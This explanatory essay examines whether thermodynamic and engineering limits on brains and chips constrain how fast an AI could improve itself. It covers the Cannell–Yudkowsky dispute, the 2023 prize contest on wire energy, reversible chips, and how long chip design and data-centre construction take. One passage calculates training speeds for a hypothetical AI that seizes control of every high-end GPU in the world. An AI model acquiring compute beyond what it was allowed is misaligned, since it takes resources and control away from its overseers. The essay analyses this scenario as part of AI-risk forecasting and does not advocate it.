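The objection succeeds against the claim that limits on chips rule out a software takeoff. Even if the brain and the best chips were both exactly at the physical limit, an AI could still find a way to do its work with a tenth of the FLOP without contradicting Landauer's reasoning.

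Cannell does offer one argument from hardware to software. In the comments on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, he wrote that the evolutionary process that made neurons so efficient also produced the brain's software over the same period. If evolution made the hardware efficient, it probably made the software efficient too.

This is weak evidence. An animal with wasteful neurons needs more food every day of its life, so selection against waste is strong and constant. It is much less clear that animals were under similar pressure to do physics or write programs with as little computation as possible. Artificial networks also show that efficient hardware can easily run a wasteful algorithm. Engineers can often delete many of a trained network's connections with little effect on its answers, so even an efficient chip running the full network does unnecessary computation.

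A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* pointed out that Einstein was a far more productive scientist than the average person, presumably without using any more FLOP, and asked why a software takeoff couldn't go further in the same direction. Cannell replied that fame exaggerates differences in ability, since most scientific credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first. He also thought that human ability levels off at the top. About 100 billion people have lived, and he saw no sign that any of them was ten times as able as John von Neumann.

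Human brains are all variations on one design, so even if Cannell is right about people, their range is weak evidence of what a different design could do with the same amount of computation. The Einstein example still shows that the energy a brain uses doesn't determine how good it is at science, though nobody can say how much of the difference can usefully be called software.

The number of chips limits a software takeoff much more than their efficiency does. Many improvements need a new training run, and in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* Cannell estimated how long one would take if an AI got control of every high-end GPU in the world. He put the total at about a million GPUs, each doing 10^15 FLOP per second, which together would do nearly 10^26 FLOP per day. He guessed that training a human-level AI takes between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP and that each step beyond it takes ten times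 more.

At the upper end of Cannell's range, the first step above human level takes 10^27 FLOP, or about twelve days on all the world's chips. At the lower end, the first two steps take around 31 hours in total, and the third takes another twelve days. Cannell says that perhaps three steps would fit into a week, which is slightly more than his own figures imply. He thought it unlikely that an AI could get that many chips. The number of chips has grown a lot since 2023, so the calculation's method is more useful than its time estimates.

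None of this depends on the Landauer limit. A million chips can do the same amount of training whether the physical limit on efficiency is close to what they already achieve or a thousand times higher.

Cannell presents the calculation as a bound on growth without software improvement, a condition that matters a lot. If, under the upper estimate, each new model finds a training method that needs a tenth of the computation, the first step above human level takes 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^27. The second would have taken 10^28, but two tenfold improvements bring it down to 10^26 as well. Every step then takes about 28 hours. The AI can keep this pace if each software improvement offsets the increase in computation for the next step. It might not find a tenfold improvement every time, though, and it would also need chips to test its ideas.

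### What the objection takes away from the case for a takeoff

Anyone who uses the objection against Cannell also has to give up Yudkowsky's factor of half a million. If thermodynamic efficiency has nothing to do with rewriting code, the waste in neurons is no reason to expect a self-editing AI to improve very far. The factor matters only if the AI builds new hardware, and in that case Cannell's limits and the time it takes to build things matter too.

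Yudkowsky also claimed that the brain's software is less than 1% efficient, though he gave no calculation to support the figure. If he is right, there is room for more than a hundredfold gain from better software. With a hundredfold gain, a company that could run 10,000 AI researchers could run a million on the same chips. But that gain is far smaller than the six orders of magnitude that people on both sides sometimes had in mind, most of which came from hardware.

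Some commenters defended a takeoff without confusing better algorithms with more efficient hardware. Mishka, a commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, imagined a leading company building an AI as good at AI research as its own staff, then running many varied copies of it. Mishka expected the copies to rely mostly on short rounds of further training and on combining existing models, with only occasional large training runs. Another commenter agreed and guessed that software could improve by one to three orders of magnitude before slow and expensive hardware changes held it up, with a central guess of a hundredfold improvement over 6 to 12 months.

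These are only guesses, but they describe a process that can happen on fixed chips and that stops at some point. Cannell agreed with much of Mishka's description. His main reservation was that current models can add to their long-term knowledge only through training, so he expected large training runs to stay important.

Software gains don't raise the physical ceiling on chips, but they do raise the amount of work an AI can do beneath it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the best possible ordinary chip does 10^14 FLOP per joule, a hundred times more than the chip in the earlier example. The energy needed for the task would then be:

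| | Today's chip (10^12 FLOP per joule) | Best possible chip (10^14 FLOP per joule) |
|---|---|---|
| Old program (10^15 FLOP) | 1,000 joules | 10 joules |
| New program (10^13 FLOP) | 10 joules | 0.1 joules |

An AI that can only edit code moves down the table, while a chip designer moves right. The gains multiply, so doing both saves a factor of 10,000. Chips are still limited to 10^14 FLOP per joule, whichever program they run.

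We therefore can't use a physical limit on chips to work out how far an AI could reduce the computation a job needs. The limit does mean that a takeoff by software alone has to end once the AI can't find a program that does the job with less computation. To go further, the AI would need more energy, better chips, or more of the same chips.

### Where the line between code and chips blurs

The distinction between algorithmic and hardware efficiency is clear when a program simply needs fewer FLOP of the same kind. It is less clear when a change in the code also changes which circuits the chip uses, because the energy used per FLOP can vary between circuits.

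This objection applies to Yudkowsky's 2021 argument that a good designer could build a general intelligence that needs fewer total operations than a brain. He reasoned that some tasks take far fewer operations when each step can use the result of the last, and that chips perform such steps far faster than neurons.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell replied that a program like this would leave nearly all of the chip idle. A modern GPU has almost 100 billion transistors. If it runs strictly one operation at a time, it finishes one per clock cycle, but in parallel it could finish tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of low-precision operations in the same cycle. At 100,000 per cycle, the step-by-step program would need 100,000 times fewer operations than a parallel one just to finish at the same time. Such programs may exist for some tasks. But a program that needed only 1,000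 times fewer operations would run 100 times slower, even though counting operations alone would make it look 1,000 times better.

Lower-precision numbers are another mixed case. Long multiplication takes 256 one-bit products for two 16-bit numbers, but only 16 for two 4-bit numbers, so a chip can do 4-bit multiplications with much smaller circuits and far less energy. Running the model on such coarse numbers without ruining its answers is a software problem, but the chip also needs 4-bit circuits, which no edit to the code can add. Switching to lower precision can raise FLOP per joule a lot, but part of the rise comes from counting smaller operations as equal to the larger ones they replace.

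Coarser numbers save energy even on a chip without special circuits for them, because the chip has fewer bits to move, and moving bits can use more energy than the arithmetic. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell estimated that a low-precision operation could use as little as 10^-15 joules, while fetching a single bit from memory one centimetre away takes around 10^-12 joules. By these figures, moving one bit that far uses as much energy as a thousand operations. A program that keeps its data close to the circuits that need it can therefore save a lot of energy without doing less arithmetic.

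There is less room to reduce numerical precision than there may seem. Going from 16 bits to 4 takes two halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit.

A network is sparse when many of its numbers are zero. Multiplications by zero can be skipped, so a network in which 90% of the weights are zero needs only a tenth of the multiplications. But many chips process numbers in solid blocks and multiply the zeros too. Sparsity saves work only if the chip can skip individual zeros, or if the program can arrange the zeros to fill whole blocks, which can then be skipped.

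Sparsity also makes it hard to say how much computation a machine is doing. Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 operations per second at its synapses, the connections between neurons. Because these operations are sparse, he treats them as equivalent to perhaps 10^16 FLOP per second on a chip that doesn't skip zeros. At the 10 watts he allows for this work, the brain does either 10^13 or 10^15 operations per joule, depending on whether you count the operations it skips. This hundredfold difference in apparent hardware efficiency comes entirely from the counting method.

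The last case is the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at a given temperature. A better algorithm doesn't change this limit, but it can lower a program's minimum energy use by erasing fewer bits. If it cuts a procedure from 10^15 erasures to 10^13, the least heat the procedure can give off at room temperature falls from 3 × 10^-6 joules to 3 × 10^-8.

Sometimes a program can avoid erasing anything. A machine that adds two numbers and keeps only the sum loses information. But if it keeps the first number and replaces only the second with the sum, it can recover the second by subtracting. It has lost nothing, so the Landauer limit doesn't require it to give off any heat.

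An ordinary chip would give off heat even when running a program that avoids erasing information, because its circuits discard the energy that represents a bit whenever the bit changes, whether or not the program can still recover the old value. Getting the full benefit of such a program would require reversible hardware, so in this case a change in the software is worth little until somebody builds that hardware.

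On a reversible machine, the minimum energy for a computation would be very low. A program that reads a million-bit document and answers yes or no could use Bennett's method to work out the answer without erasing any intermediate results, then erase the document for a minimum of about 3 × 10^-15 joules. That minimum would be the same even if the reasoning took 10^15 steps. On the machines people actually build, the minimum depends on how many bits the procedure erases along the way, and we can't derive from physics the fewest steps a task like research needs.

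## Calculations of how near brains and chips are to physical limits

Yudkowsky (2021) estimated, in one sentence of a long imaginary dialogue in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, that a brain spends roughly half a million times more energy on its computation than thermodynamics requires at body temperature. He reasoned that neurons must pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of their fibres before they can fire again, but he did not show a calculation.

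The dialogue mostly criticizes attempts to forecast when human-level AI will arrive by working out when computers will match the brain's operations per second. To support his view that a skilled designer could do better than the brain, Yudkowsky compared neurons with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the fuel used by cells. The enzyme is over 1.5 billion years old and may be close to 100% efficient. He reasoned that if neurons are so much worse after all the time evolution has had to improve them, the brain's software for general intelligence must be worse still, because it is much younger than neurons.

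This comparison mixes two meanings of efficiency. ATP synthase converts energy from one form to another, so its efficiency is the share that comes out in the useful form. A computer eventually turns all of its energy into heat, so we can only compare that heat with the minimum needed for the computation. That minimum depends on what counts as one operation and on what kind of machine performs it. Yudkowsky's critics and defenders chose differently on both points, which is why they disagreed by a factor of 100,000.

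### Cannell's estimate

In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Cannell reached a very different figure, arguing that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the energy limit for a computer of its size. He thought this mattered a lot for takeoff, because chips would have little improvement left by the time they matched the brain. If the brain were six orders of magnitude short of the limit, chips could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching it, and an AI might make those improvements much faster.

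The calculation starts with the energy needed to hold one bit. An energy barrier keeps the bit in its state, but random thermal motion sometimes knocks it over the barrier. The chance of this is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier and kT is about 0.026 electronvolts (eV) at room temperature.

| Height of the barrier | Chance of an error |
|---|---|
| 0.018 eV (the Landauer limit) | 50% |
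| 0.1 eV | 2% |
| 1 eV | 2 in 10^17 |

Cannell says a practical computer needs much more energy than the Landauer limit, because a bit at that limit is wrong half the time. He allows 0.1 eV for a machine that tolerates errors and 1 eV for a reliable one. Even 1 eV is slightly low for a big chip. If its transistors switch 10^19 times a second in total, the formula gives about 160 errors a second at 1 eV, and reducing that to one or two a month takes about 1.5 eV.

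Brains and chips both consist mostly of wiring, so Cannell also estimates the energy needed to send a bit along a wire. He divides the wire into tiles about a nanometre long, which is roughly the quantum wavelength of an electron with 1 eV of energy. He treats each tile as a computer that passes a bit to its neighbour and uses one bit's worth of energy to do so. A millimetre of wire contains a million tiles, so at 1 eV per tile, sending one bit one millimetre takes a million eV, or about 160 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules). Cannell rounds this to 100. At 0.1 eV per tile it would be about 10. The wires on real chips use between 10 and 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and Cannell took this match as strong support for his model.

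His figures imply that the brain has about a million kilometres of fibres, each carrying around 10 bits a second. At 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, the brain needs at least 1 watt for its wiring. The lower-energy, less reliable tiles would reduce this minimum to 0.1 watts.

The third part is the synapse, which in Cannell's account multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength, much as an artificial network multiplies an input by a weight. It does this in analog form, representing the answer by a number of charged particles. Random fluctuations in that number grow with its square root, so telling 256 levels apart (8 bits of precision) takes roughly 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell's own formula gives about 100,000, which at 0.1 eV each comes to 10,000 eV per synaptic operation. He estimates that the brain does 10^14 to 10^15 of these operations a second, which takes roughly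 0.1 to 1 watt.

The combined minimum for wiring and synapses comes to between 0.2 and 2 watts. Cannell puts the brain's actual power at about 10 watts, which is 5 to 50 times that minimum.

This minimum assumes a brain the size of ours. A smaller one would have shorter wires and use less energy, and Cannell thinks the brain is probably about ten times wider than it needs to be. But in a brain a tenth as wide, the same heat would have to escape from a surface a hundred times smaller. He calculates that if the surface could lose heat only by radiation, it would reach about 1,180 kelvin. Blood and liquid coolants carry heat away much faster than radiation, so the calculation only illustrates why cooling limits how compact a brain can be.

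Cannell applied the same method to the graphics chips of 2021. They used around 100 watts where ideal single-electron transistors would need 1 watt, and after allowing for their wiring, he put them one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limit. He thought they would be much less efficient at running a network the size of the brain, because its weights would be in separate memory about 3 centimetres away. Reading 10^15 bits over that distance takes about 3,000 joules, and doing so 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts. In a brain, each weight stays in its synapse and only the neurons' outputs travel far, so about 10,000 times less data has to move.

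### Which limit?

Cannell found Yudkowsky's figure absurd because of how little energy it would leave for each synaptic operation. At 10^14 operations a second on 10 watts, each operation uses 10^-13 joules, or about 600,000 eV. A millionfold improvement would leave 0.6 eV per operation, which Cannell reckoned is too little for a single reliable bit, let alone for multiplying two numbers.

DaemonicSigil's reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes each energy figure in that calculation. A reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, but a machine doesn't have to lose the barrier's energy when it erases the bit. It can in principle recover nearly all of that energy and lose only the Landauer minimum. Cannell took his formula from a paper by Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing. DaemonicSigil pointed out that Frank assumes total loss in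 only one part of the paper and later says that a machine could recover some of the energy.

The energy needed for an analog multiplication is also avoidable, because a computer can multiply digitally instead. A digital machine that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and erases both has to erase 16 bits. At about 0.02 eV per bit, this takes about 0.32 eV.

Wiring has no minimum energy requirement for moving a bit. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. The energy used to set it moving can be recovered when it slows down. Light in a fibre and current in a superconductor come close to this on Earth, and some superconductors work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

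Dividing the brain's 600,000 eV per operation by each of these prices gives very different answers:

| Assumed minimum for one synaptic operation | Energy | How far the brain is above it |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing 16 bits at the Landauer limit | 0.32 eV | 2 million times |
| One reliable bit, with all its energy lost | 1 eV | 600,000 times |
| An 8-bit analog multiplication | 10,000 eV | 60 times |
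| The same, plus a share of 1 watt of wiring | 70,000 eV | 9 times |

Yudkowsky's figure of half a million is close to the first two rows, and Cannell's single order of magnitude is the last row. The arithmetic is sound throughout, but Yudkowsky and Cannell disagree about which machine to compare the brain with.

Cannell replied that he meant conventional, irreversible computers, which are the only kind people know how to build and which include the brain. Such computers do lose all the energy of each bit. He added that he had relied on several physicists besides Frank for the figure of about 1 eV. When a commenter said that "thermodynamic limits" made his claim sound stronger than it was, he agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" more often.

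He also argued, in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, that Yudkowsky must have meant conventional computers too. Yudkowsky blamed the waste on pumping ions, which would be a strange complaint if he were comparing the brain with an exotic superconducting machine. This is a reasonable reading of the whole passage, but "thermodynamic limit" normally means the minimum that the laws of physics allow, and on that meaning the half-million figure is about right.

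DaemonicSigil's main complaint was about this wording. A limit derived from thermodynamics would hold for anything an AI could invent, but one that depends on superconductors being impractical holds only until somebody makes them practical or finds another way to move bits using little energy. Even if the brain turned out to be the most efficient computer anyone could build, the reason would be engineering difficulties, not the second law of thermodynamics.

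### The prize contest

On 26 April 2023, two days after DaemonicSigil's post, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced a contest in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. He was impressed by Cannell's analysis, puzzled that so few people discussed it, and unable to assess it himself. He said he would reward serious technical engagement that moved the debate forward, and would not judge who was right.

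In the comments, Yudkowsky wrote that about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules carry each signal across a synapse, and that the neuron then has to pump them back, along with the thousands of ions that flood through its membrane. Each of these steps is irreversible, so he couldn't see how the whole process could be within even three orders of magnitude of the limit. Cannell answered that a synapse does more than pass on a single bit. It reads a stored weight, multiplies by it and updates it, and an analog device needs many particles to do this precisely. Yudkowsky said this still didn't explain why 10,000-fold redundancy was necessary.

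How much of the redundancy is useful depends on the precision a synapse needs. In an analog device, removing one bit of precision cuts the number of particles needed to about a quarter. Cannell assumed 8 bits, partly because artificial networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per weight while they learn, but the measurements of real synapses that he cites average around 5. At 5 bits, the minimum energy for an operation falls 64-fold, from 10,000 eV to about 160 eV. Cannell argues that synapses vary widely and the most precise ones use most of the energy, so the average energy per operation falls less than the typical energy does. He may be right, but if he isn't, his case that the brain is near the limit depends almost entirely on the wiring.

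Neuroscientists who have tallied the cortex's energy use find that it uses far more energy to send signals than to compute with them. These tallies don't show that a different device would need as much energy.

The contest weakened Cannell's model most in its treatment of wiring. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, denied that a wire is a chain of tiles copying bits to each other. If the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long is raised over a tenth of a nanosecond, the signal crosses the wire in about a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises along the whole wire practically at once. Landauer's argument applies when a copying step reduces four possible states of two bits (00, 01, 10 and 11) to two (00 and 11). Here, neighbouring stretches of wire never held different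 values, so there are no extra states to eliminate.

Byrnes gives a more ordinary explanation of the energy lost in real wires, based on their capacitance. A wire and the metal around it form a small capacitor, and charging it to voltage V takes energy CV², where C is the capacitance. One millimetre of wire on a chip might have a capacitance of about 90 femtofarads, so charging it to half a volt takes about 22 femtojoules. The value on the wire changes only about half the time, so the average is around 11 femtojoules per bit. This is within the range of both real chips and Cannell's tile model, although the calculation doesn't assume tiles.

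Half a volt is far more than the wire itself needs. By Byrnes's estimate, 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send a bit reliably through the electrical noise in a wire. The voltage is about 700 times higher because the transistors at the ends need it. Since energy grows with the square of voltage, the wires use roughly half a million times more energy than they have to. (The match with Yudkowsky's figure is a coincidence.)

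Ege Erdil, another participant, thought the tile model made little physical sense but suspected that attempts to beat its numbers by a wide margin would fail. He suggested testing the model on a real cable. The commenter spxtr, who works in nanoelectronics, did the calculation for 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces it.

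Suppose 1 watt of signal at 5 gigahertz enters one end of the cable. According to the manufacturer's figures, about a tenth of a watt reaches the other end and the rest turns into heat. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the maximum rate at which a channel can carry information, based on its bandwidth and signal-to-noise ratio. With only thermal noise in the cable, that maximum is about 160 billion bits a second. Dividing the 0.9 watts lost by this rate and by the cable's length of 100,000 millimetres gives a loss of about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Cannell's lowest figure was about 10, more than 150 times as high.

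The result barely depends on the assumptions. Raising the noise tenfold or a hundredfold brings the loss to about 0.07 femtojoules, and much heavier losses in the cable don't double it. A practical link would fall short of the Shannon–Hartley maximum, and the calculation omits the electronics at each end, but a factor of 150 leaves a wide margin for both.

Figures for ordinary circuit boards support the same conclusion. Signal Integrity Journal's *How Interconnects Work* gives 10 milliwatts as the power delivered to a line carrying 112 billion bits a second with a 1-volt signal, or about 89 femtojoules per bit for the entire line. Even if all that energy were lost, a line longer than 9 millimetres would use less than 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

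Cannell objected that real coaxial systems, counted as complete devices, use about as much energy as his model predicts. He also said that if you have room for a thick cable, you might as well send light. But he granted that he had no strong fundamental reason why a wave in a wire couldn't carry a signal reversibly, so he can no longer claim that his figure is a physical minimum for wires in general. His remaining claim is an observation about thin wires on crowded chips, where engineers actually get 10 to 100 femtojoules.

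The organiser announced the results in July 2023, after more than a hundred comments, and singled out Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, Erdil and spxtr for praise. He had once been sympathetic enough to Cannell's view to give a talk on it, but was now much more sceptical. He wrote that the tile model "seems likely invalid", though he still found many of Cannell's points about the trade-offs in designing brains and computers sensible. He described himself as a layman and had awarded the prizes for novel and substantive arguments, so the awards are no evidence about the physics. The cable calculation is much better evidence because anyone can check it.

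Neither Byrnes nor spxtr showed that a brain made of neurons could use less energy. A nerve fibre renews its signal along its length, more like a chain of amplifiers than a copper wire, and fibres may not be able to do much better. But AI hardware can use other materials, and in principle wiring made from them could use less energy than nerve fibres do.

### Why chips are stuck at half a volt

Nearly all chips use a type of circuit called CMOS, whose transistors are switches with an energy barrier inside. Voltage on a transistor's gate raises or lowers the barrier. Some electrons always have enough thermal energy to get over it, so a transistor leaks current even when it is switched off. At room temperature, each 60-millivolt change in gate voltage changes the leakage by at most a factor of ten.

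Half a volt therefore lets a transistor carry about 10^8 times as much current when on as when off. A quarter of a volt would cut the energy of each switch to a quarter, but it would also shrink this ratio to about 10^4. Each of the tens of billions of transistors on a modern chip would then leak a ten-thousandth of its full current when off. This limit comes from thermodynamics, but it applies only to switches that use voltage to move a barrier in front of single electrons. Byrnes's estimate for wires and Cannell's both ultimately depend on kT, so their agreement is less surprising than it looks.

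Byrnes lists several ways round the limit, drawing on the work of Eli Yablonovitch, a professor at Berkeley. One is to put a tiny voltage converter in front of every transistor, so that the wires can run at a millivolt. Another is a mechanical switch whose moving part carries the charge of a hundred or a thousand electrons, so that a small voltage can move it despite thermal noise. A third replaces the barrier with quantum tunnelling. Yablonovitch directed a research centre on the problem with $50 million of public funding over ten years, and some of the devices exist as laboratory demonstrations. Byrnes thinks that at least some of them break no physical law, but he doesn't expect any of them to reach commercial chips. He is equally doubtful that light will replace most of the wiring on a chip.

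Heat is a separate obstacle. Victor Zhirnov and colleagues (2003), whom Cannell cites, worked out the smallest and fastest switch that could run at the Landauer energy. Quantum uncertainty sets its length at about 1.5 nanometres and its switching time at about 0.04 picoseconds. Packed as tightly as possible and all running at full speed, these switches would give off several million watts per square centimetre, compared with around a hundred for a graphics chip. Engineers would therefore have to space out even perfect switches, or run them slowly, to be able to cool them.

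Cannell treated the slowdown in chips as evidence for his view of the brain. He asked why, if the brain were six orders of magnitude from the limit, chips would be running out of room to improve while the brain is still more energy-efficient. Most of the answer is the voltage floor: CMOS transistors need about half a volt, which would limit chips however inefficient brains were.

### Reversible chips

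The most radical way to save energy is to recover and reuse what is stored in each wire. When a chip connects a wire abruptly to its power supply, it loses ½CV² as heat. If the supply voltage rises gradually over a time t, the loss is only about (RC/t) × CV², where R is the resistance and RC is the time the wire naturally takes to charge. When t is a hundred times RC, the loss is a fiftieth of that from abrupt charging. The circuit can also draw the stored energy back out just as gradually and reuse it, provided that the computation is reversible, so that the circuit always retains the information about which wires hold a charge.

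The drawback is that reversible machines are slower. A circuit that takes a hundred times longer over each step needs a hundred times as many copies to do the same work in the same time, and chips are expensive. In his comments on the prize announcement, Cannell adds that reversible machines have to keep their intermediate results for longer. He also says they are sensitive to noise, because they lose the error correction that an ordinary chip gets automatically whenever it erases a bit.

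In 2023 Cannell described the field as more or less one researcher, Michael Frank, and some graduate students, and it has grown a little since. Frank left for Vaire Computing, a start-up that designs reversible chips, and in 2025 the company reported a test chip that recovered part of the energy its circuits used. Recovering half of the energy only doubles a chip's efficiency, and a hundredfold gain would require recovering 99% of it. A test circuit is also far from a processor that could run a large neural network, so Cannell's decision to leave reversible computing out of near-term forecasts still looks reasonable.

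### Joules per operation, operations per task

If we settled every dispute about bits and wires, we would know the least energy per operation for a given kind of machine, and so the most operations it could do with a given supply of energy. For example, an ordinary computer at body temperature must use at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules to erase each bit, so on 10 watts it can erase at most about 3 × 10^21 bits a second.

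If the brain works like such a computer, this also caps how much the brain can compute, and perhaps how much computation it would take to replace it. The researcher Joseph Carlsmith put this idea to the physicist David Wolpert in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). Wolpert thought that because the brain uses so much energy, it was reasonable to presume that evolution had optimised it heavily for thermodynamic efficiency. But he also said that we are "basically clueless about how the brain's computation works" and so can't yet state the problem precisely.

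Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, used limits of this sort. A commenter on the prize results stressed that a cap on what the brain does can show that a certain amount of computation would be enough to match it, but not that a smaller amount would be too little.

The same commenter objected to comparing synaptic operations with FLOP at all. Anyone can test whether a machine rated at a million FLOP per second multiplies a million pairs of numbers in a second, but nobody can give a brain 10^14 multiplications and get the answers back. A person takes minutes to multiply two long decimals, which is less than 0.008 FLOP per second. Synaptic operations contribute to intelligence only through the way the brain arranges them, and the energy they use doesn't show whether a different arrangement could achieve the same result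 with fewer operations.

Cannell accepts part of this. *Brain Efficiency* explicitly leaves out software efficiency, and he wrote in the comments that "we are limited by algorithmic knowledge". He thought that, with the right algorithms, about 1,000 graphics chips of the time could run 1,000 instances of a brain-sized network, each using around a kilowatt, a hundred times as much as a brain. He didn't think the higher power use mattered much commercially, because a human worker costs 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the raw energy their body uses.

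Byrnes similarly argued during the contest that an AI using 1,000 times as much power as a human brain would still cost less per hour in electricity than the minimum wage. At 20 kilowatts and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost $2 an hour. He expected the world to run out of chips long before it ran out of electricity for them. Cannell largely agreed, but added that all the world's power, which he put at under 5 terawatts, would run at most 250 million such AIs.

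Both of these estimates take the amount of computation per AI as given. Yudkowsky argues in his dialogue that the hardware needed for a given level of intelligence falls as people learn more about how to build it.

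## The record of how fast chips improve and multiply

An AI can't change the chip it runs on by rewriting its code. To get more computing power from hardware, it has to design a better chip and have someone make it, or get more existing chips. The chip industry has been improving chips and producing more of them for decades, and its record gives a fair idea of how long both take.

### Gains per joule and per dollar

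Most of the recent measurements come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI models, chips and data centres. Its *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, says the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by roughly 40% a year. The same page gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is inconsistent, since efficiency would double in 2.1 years at 40% a year and in 2.7 years at 29%. One of the page's examples falls between these rates. Nvidia's B200 chip of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of 32% a year. Epoch AI's earlier *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found a doubling every two years. A range of about 30% to 40% a year covers all of these.

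At 40% a year, chips would take 39 years to improve by a factor of half a million, the gap Yudkowsky estimated between the brain and the thermodynamic limit.

Performance per dollar has recently improved a little faster. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, average performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. It hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown 32% a year.

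### Smaller numbers and better transistors

Much of this progress came from lower-precision arithmetic. Chips once trained neural networks with 32-bit numbers, and many now use 8 or 4 bits. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second. Newer chips also have tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Together, lower precision and tensor cores account for about half of the improvement in chip performance since they appeared, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also finds that performance per chip rose by 36% a year even at a constant 16-bit precision and without tensor cores.

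How much more computation a dollar buys on a newer chip can depend heavily on the arithmetic used. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, cost six times as much as its P100, from 2016, and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. But in 32-bit arithmetic, by Epoch AI's figures, the H100 is only about 7.2 times as fast, so it did just 20% more computation per dollar. This comparison puts the H100 at a disadvantage because it leaves idle the tensor cores that take up much of the chip's area. Even so, nearly all of the seventeenfold gain depended on developers finding ways to train networks with less precise numbers.

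Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has broken down his company's progress in more detail. As Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, tells it, a single Nvidia chip became about 5,000 times faster at running neural networks in twelve years:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings (upper value) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16–32× | 5.0 |
| Instructions that do more work each | 12.5× | 3.6 |
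| Better transistors | 2.5–3× | 1.6 |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 1.0 |
| Larger chips | 2× | 1.0 |

The upper values multiply to 4,800, or about twelve doublings. Better transistors supplied fewer than two of those doublings, although the split depends partly on how the gains are attributed, since smaller transistors also make room for the circuits that produce the other gains.

The second row of the table covers overhead, the energy a chip uses to fetch and decode an instruction. Dally estimates this at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), whatever the instruction does. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add uses only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is twenty times the useful work. An instruction that multiplies small blocks of numbers does 110 picojoules of arithmetic for the same overhead. Engineers can't repeat this gain, because removing all the remaining overhead would save only about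 a fifth of the instruction's energy.

By Dally's count, energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold over the same twelve years, or 81% a year. His figure is much higher than Epoch AI's largely because he counts a 4-bit operation as equal to a 32-bit one. Epoch AI thinks chipmakers had taken most of the easy gains from smaller formats by 2025. Dally expects perhaps another factor of ten from hardware, through better handling of zeros, number formats and data movement, and a further factor of 10 to 100 from more efficient models. He works for the company that sells the chips, and his slides give no dates for these gains.

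### From a new design to a working data centre

Designing a leading AI chip usually takes two to three years. Engineers choose its overall structure, describe the circuits in code, check the code for errors, and lay out billions of transistors and the wires between them. A factory, or fab, then spends three months or more processing the first silicon wafers. If tests reveal a serious mistake, the engineers correct the design and wait for new wafers. Nvidia announced its Rubin generation in June 2024, and Epoch AI notes that the company had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026.

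The chips then need somewhere to run. The table's design and testing times are rough industry figures, and the rest come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

| Step | Typical time | What an AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Design a chip | 2–3 years | Most of it, in principle |
| Make and test the first chips | 6–12 months | Repeat rounds caused by mistakes |
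| Buy tens of thousands of existing chips | About 6 months | Little |
| Build a data centre | 1–2 years | Planning and permits |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years | Planning and permits |
| Re-equip a fab | About 2 years | Little |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years | Planning and permits |

Adding up the rows would overstate the total because many of these steps overlap. For example, a company can put up the building while a fab makes the chips. Epoch AI gives a construction time of about 2.1 years for a data centre that draws a gigawatt, while GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years between the start of construction and operation. After the roof is finished, Epoch AI normally allows another 150 days for fitting out the interior, installing racks of chips and connecting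 the network.

Elon Musk's company xAI got its Colossus data centre running in 122 days, so money and urgency can drastically cut the time this takes. But xAI was installing chips that Nvidia had already designed and could already make.

If an AI cut the design stage from thirty months to one, the first wafers would still take about three months, testing and corrections perhaps another three, and volume production several more. The new chips would reach data centres most of a year after the AI started work. An AI could reduce mistakes and plan the work better, but the wafers would still have to pass through the machines. Fabs also wait 12 to 18 months for new equipment, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most complex machines, which print the finest patterns on the silicon. Robots might eventually speed up construction, though Epoch AI calls this very speculative.

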